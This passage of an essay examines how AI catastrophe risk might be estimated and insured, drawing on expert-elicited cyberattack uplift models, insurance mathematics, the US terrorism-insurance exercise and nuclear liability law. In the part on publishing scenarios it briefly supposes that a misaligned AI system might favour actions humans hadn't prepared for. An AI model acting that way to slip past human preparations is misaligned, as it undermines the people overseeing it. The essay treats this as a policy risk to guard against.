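They first estimated these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they asked how each would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve a given task in one of two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The tests link a model's measured ability to real-world damage, which capability thresholds do not do.

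Supplying the numbers took a lot of work. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with a range and reasons for each. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. For the other scenarios, they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

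In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. It was considerably higher still with an AI system that could solve every task in the tests. No single factor explained the increase. AI seemed to increase both the number of attacks and their success, and neither beginners nor experts consistently gained more from it.

The estimates were highly uncertain. The human experts broadly agreed about probabilities, which can't go above 1, but much less about the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder, so the estimates were weakest for the most capable AI. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did,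 but this isn't evidence of accuracy, because one model played all five. One human gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for attackers without AI, apparently without noticing. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

The models also went out of date quickly. They were based on a state-of-the-art system that solved 55 percent of Cybench, but by the end of 2025 the best score was 82 percent. Once AI solves everything in a test, the score can't rise any further even if the danger does, so the researchers have to find a harder test and question the experts again.

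*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to calculate the expected harm implied by company thresholds. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, because most losses go unreported or occur outside the United States.

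If AI raised both the number of cyberattacks and their success rate by 20 percent, damage would rise by 44 percent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). That is an extra $220 billion a year on the central estimate of global cybercrime damage, $44 billion on the low estimate and $440 billion on the high one. California's legal definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion in property damage from one incident. That threshold isn't directly comparable with a yearly total, but it is only 0.2 percent of the central estimate, so no one could detect an increase of that size in the world's cybercrime figures.

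Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for the other inputs, including how much more harm a model does when its weights are public. They found too little evidence to calculate any figure for biological weapons, which suggests that the companies' thresholds for such weapons can't yet be based on expected harm.

### Scenarios nobody has seen

PRA can only include pathways that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to identify and quantify more of them. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. One team writes a detailed story about a possible catastrophe, which moves it from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate team of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such a catastrophe would happen and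 what it would cost. An agency publishes the story with the new estimate of total risk, and the teams repeat the process.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. In a compound Poisson process, catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate λ, and the size of each loss is also random, with an average of ξ. The expected loss per year is λξ.

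An analyst estimates λ for past catastrophes by dividing the number of catastrophes by the years of observation, and ξ by averaging the losses. If a catastrophe has never happened, the first calculation gives zero and the second divides by zero, so the underwriters have to supply both values. Adding the observed and imagined losses gives what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices an imaginable disaster only with probability π.

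In an invented case, suppose AI accidents that have already happened cost $50 million each and occur twice a year, while an imagined attack on cloud-computing companies would cost $20 billion and happen once a century:

Observed: 2 × $50 million = $100 million a year

Imagined: 1/100 × $20 billion = $200 million a year

The full estimate is $300 million a year. If π is 0.25, the analyst who doesn't speculate counts only a quarter of the imagined loss on average and estimates $150 million. The shortfall is (1 − π)λξ = 0.75 × $200 million = $150 million.

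The formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own figures, so it doesn't show that speculation makes estimates more accurate. If the underwriters expect the cloud attack once in ten years when the true rate is once a century, their total is $2.1 billion, seven times too high, while the analyst who ignored most of the danger is off by only a factor of two. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but averaging those out would not remove an exaggeration that the underwriters share.

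The underwriters also have to decide what event they are rating. A story set on a named street at 11 in the morning has practically no chance of coming true as written, so they have to rate the whole class of similar attacks. If two stories belong to overlapping classes, adding their losses counts part of the risk twice. The model also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new method, and that damage to a power grid would spread to other systems.

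### The terrorism-insurance exercise

American insurers already do part of this every year. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a programme in which private insurers offer terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016, the Treasury has collected data from the insurers each year in an exercise that includes a hypothetical attack. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the exercise works and proposes a version for AI.

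One scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The Treasury specified the street corner, the quantity of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers worked out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, whose service returns within a week. All but small insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

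The exercise shows that a government can repeatedly get hundreds of companies to estimate the cost of an event that has never happened. Insurers could use much of the same skill to estimate losses from AI-enabled attacks, because a blackout does the same damage whether or not the attackers used AI.

However, the Treasury mainly asks for losses, not for the probability of the attack. Most of the exercise is therefore a consequence-only assessment, like the 1957 reactor study. This makes it a good precedent for estimating ξ but hardly one for estimating λ, which is the harder half of the proposal. The loss estimates for an attack like the one in the Atlanta scenario also can't be checked, because no such attack has taken place.

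### Whether vivid stories inflate the estimates

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an earthquake in California is only one possible cause of such a flood. Dread may add to the effect if people react to a catastrophe as they did to the imaginary electric shocks, paying little attention to its probability.

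The main reason for keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is that a writer who has spent weeks making a disaster coherent and detailed may find it hard to call it a one-in-a-million event. An underwriter who had no part in writing it can more easily do so. Carpenter and colleagues expect this discipline to calm exaggerated fears of AI.

Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model is less reassuring than the proposal. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, a single inflated estimate can push the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay the technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it. If the underwriters are calm and become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, the process improves the estimate. The model assumes one kind of underwriter or the other, so it can't show which kind real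 underwriters would be.

Researchers could test whether vivid detail changes the rates underwriters assign to AI disasters by giving some underwriters a vivid account of one and others a bare description of the same class of event. If the first group's rates were much higher, the agency could ask underwriters for the rate before they read the story and use the story only to estimate the damage.

Publishing the scenarios also carries risks. Carpenter and colleagues note that attackers could learn from them, and that a misaligned AI system might favour actions humans hadn't prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though fewer people could then check them.

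### Nuclear liability and the case for copying it

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set out in advance who would pay for a reactor accident. Private insurers pooled $60 million of cover, the government promised another $500 million, and Congress capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two. The worst case in that year's government study was $7 billion in damage, so the $560 million would have covered 8 percent.

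Congress later moved most of the burden to the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors, the fund comes to

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion

This would again be about 8 percent of the Fukushima disaster's estimated $190 billion cost, though that figure includes dismantling the plant, which isn't a liability to other people. Carpenter and colleagues report that losses exceeded $240 billion in one of the Treasury's modelled terrorist attacks on nuclear plants.

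Insurers also had reasons to prevent accidents. The liability pool sends engineers to inspect plants and considers their findings when setting premiums. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. The plant owners' mutual insurer requires them to be members of the institute. Because every owner pays for a serious accident at any plant, each has a financial interest in how the others behave. But the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement in safety is due to insurance.

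Critics call the cap a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it and the owners pay nothing for that protection. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a very large accident. A $190 billion accident would exceed the fund by about $175 billion. If that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the protection is worth $1.75 million a year per reactor, but if it happens once in 10 million, the protection is worth only $17,500. Published estimates differ for a similar reason. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

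Defenders reply that bankruptcy limits every company's liability anyway. Without the Act, victims could sue for the full amount and then find that the owner had far less than $15.5 billion. This is a good argument for a compulsory fund but a weak one for a cap, since Congress could require the fund and still let victims sue for the rest.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the nuclear model to AI. Trout would make the developers of the most advanced models liable, even if they were not negligent, for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to insure against that liability. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little financial reason to prevent one, but its insurer would have to pay and so would have a reason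 to study the risk, monitor the developer and press for stricter rules.

Including near misses is a good idea because they would produce a record long before any disaster, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse might have done. The limit on liability has the same weakness as in the nuclear case, since a developer saves nothing by reducing losses above it. Insurance also can't compensate anyone after human extinction. In a companion paper, Trout proposes that the government cover the uninsurable part and charge developers a fee, using a survey of experts to estimate the risk. Judging by the surveys so far, the fee would depend heavily on which experts the government asked.

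Some insurance already covers ordinary AI losses, but no country has adopted a scheme like Trout's for catastrophic ones. Gabriel Weil, writing in *AI Frontiers*, prefers compulsory liability insurance to letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

### How far an AI model resembles a reactor

All of these proposals assume that AI is enough like a reactor, or a terrorist target, for the method to work. The main differences are these:

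| | Reactor | AI model | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Pumps and valves with failure records | No separate parts with known failure rates | Calculating a failure rate from components |
| Behaviour | Follows known physics | Testers may discover abilities after training | Listing the pathways |
| Causes of harm | Mostly faults, mistakes and natural events | Also people who adapt to the safeguards | Treating probabilities as fixed |
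| Location | One site | Many copies, some outside the developer's control | Spreading losses among policyholders |
| Lifetime | Decades | Often months | Keeping the assessment up to date |

The contrast between nuclear power and AI can be overstated. Engineers understood the physics at Three Mile Island but hadn't foreseen that operators would switch off the pumps. Few companies build either reactors or the most advanced AI models, though anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. AI is easier to assess in one respect, because a developer can test a safeguard 30,000 times to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which is impossible with reactor meltdowns, and the result applies to every identical copy.

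Listing pathways therefore still works for AI, as long as nobody treats the list as complete. So does estimating the probability of individual steps that testers can repeat. Multiplying those estimates into a yearly probability of disaster is much less reliable, mainly because attackers can change their methods. Suppose one route to a catastrophe has a probability of 3 in 10,000 and another 1 in 10,000. In a reactor, blocking the first removes three-quarters of the total, because fixing one part doesn't make another fail more often. If the routes are methods of attack, some of the people who would have used the first will switch to the second, so the benefit may be much smaller.

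For the same reason, a ranking of pathways goes out of date sooner for AI than it did for reactors. Small leaks remained a leading danger for years after the Reactor Safety Study identified them. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes continual monitoring of AI risk, points out that the risk can change with a model's data, computing power or deployment even if the assessor's method stays the same. The new American rules for reactors require an updated risk assessment at least every five years. An AI company would need one for every major release, but the expert surveys behind Murray's models took weeks or months for a single scenario. Companies would therefore probably have to use AI to produce many of the estimates, even though it tends to give lower ones than people do.

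Damage estimates are the part of scenario underwriting that transfers best to AI, since they depend on hospitals, power grids and buildings that insurers already know. Frequency estimates transfer worst. Having different people write the scenarios and underwrite them takes little effort and would be sensible for AI even if the estimates stayed rough.

Insurers have the most trouble when many customers use copies of the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an error that costs $10 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer will pay more than $50 million in fewer than one year in a thousand. But if all the hospitals use the same model and one flaw causes errors at all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in a thousand years. The expected loss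 is the same, but the insurer needs 200 times as much money in reserve. It could limit how many users of any one model it covers, or leave such losses to a government fund, as happens under the terrorism programme.

A shared fund like the nuclear one would also have few contributors. Five AI developers would each have to pledge about $3 billion to match what 95 reactors provide. The insurer's right to inspect would transfer to AI more easily. METR could review Anthropic's research only on terms the company accepted, and had to publish without most of its best evidence. If the law required developers to carry insurance, an insurer could refuse to sell it until it had seen the evidence.
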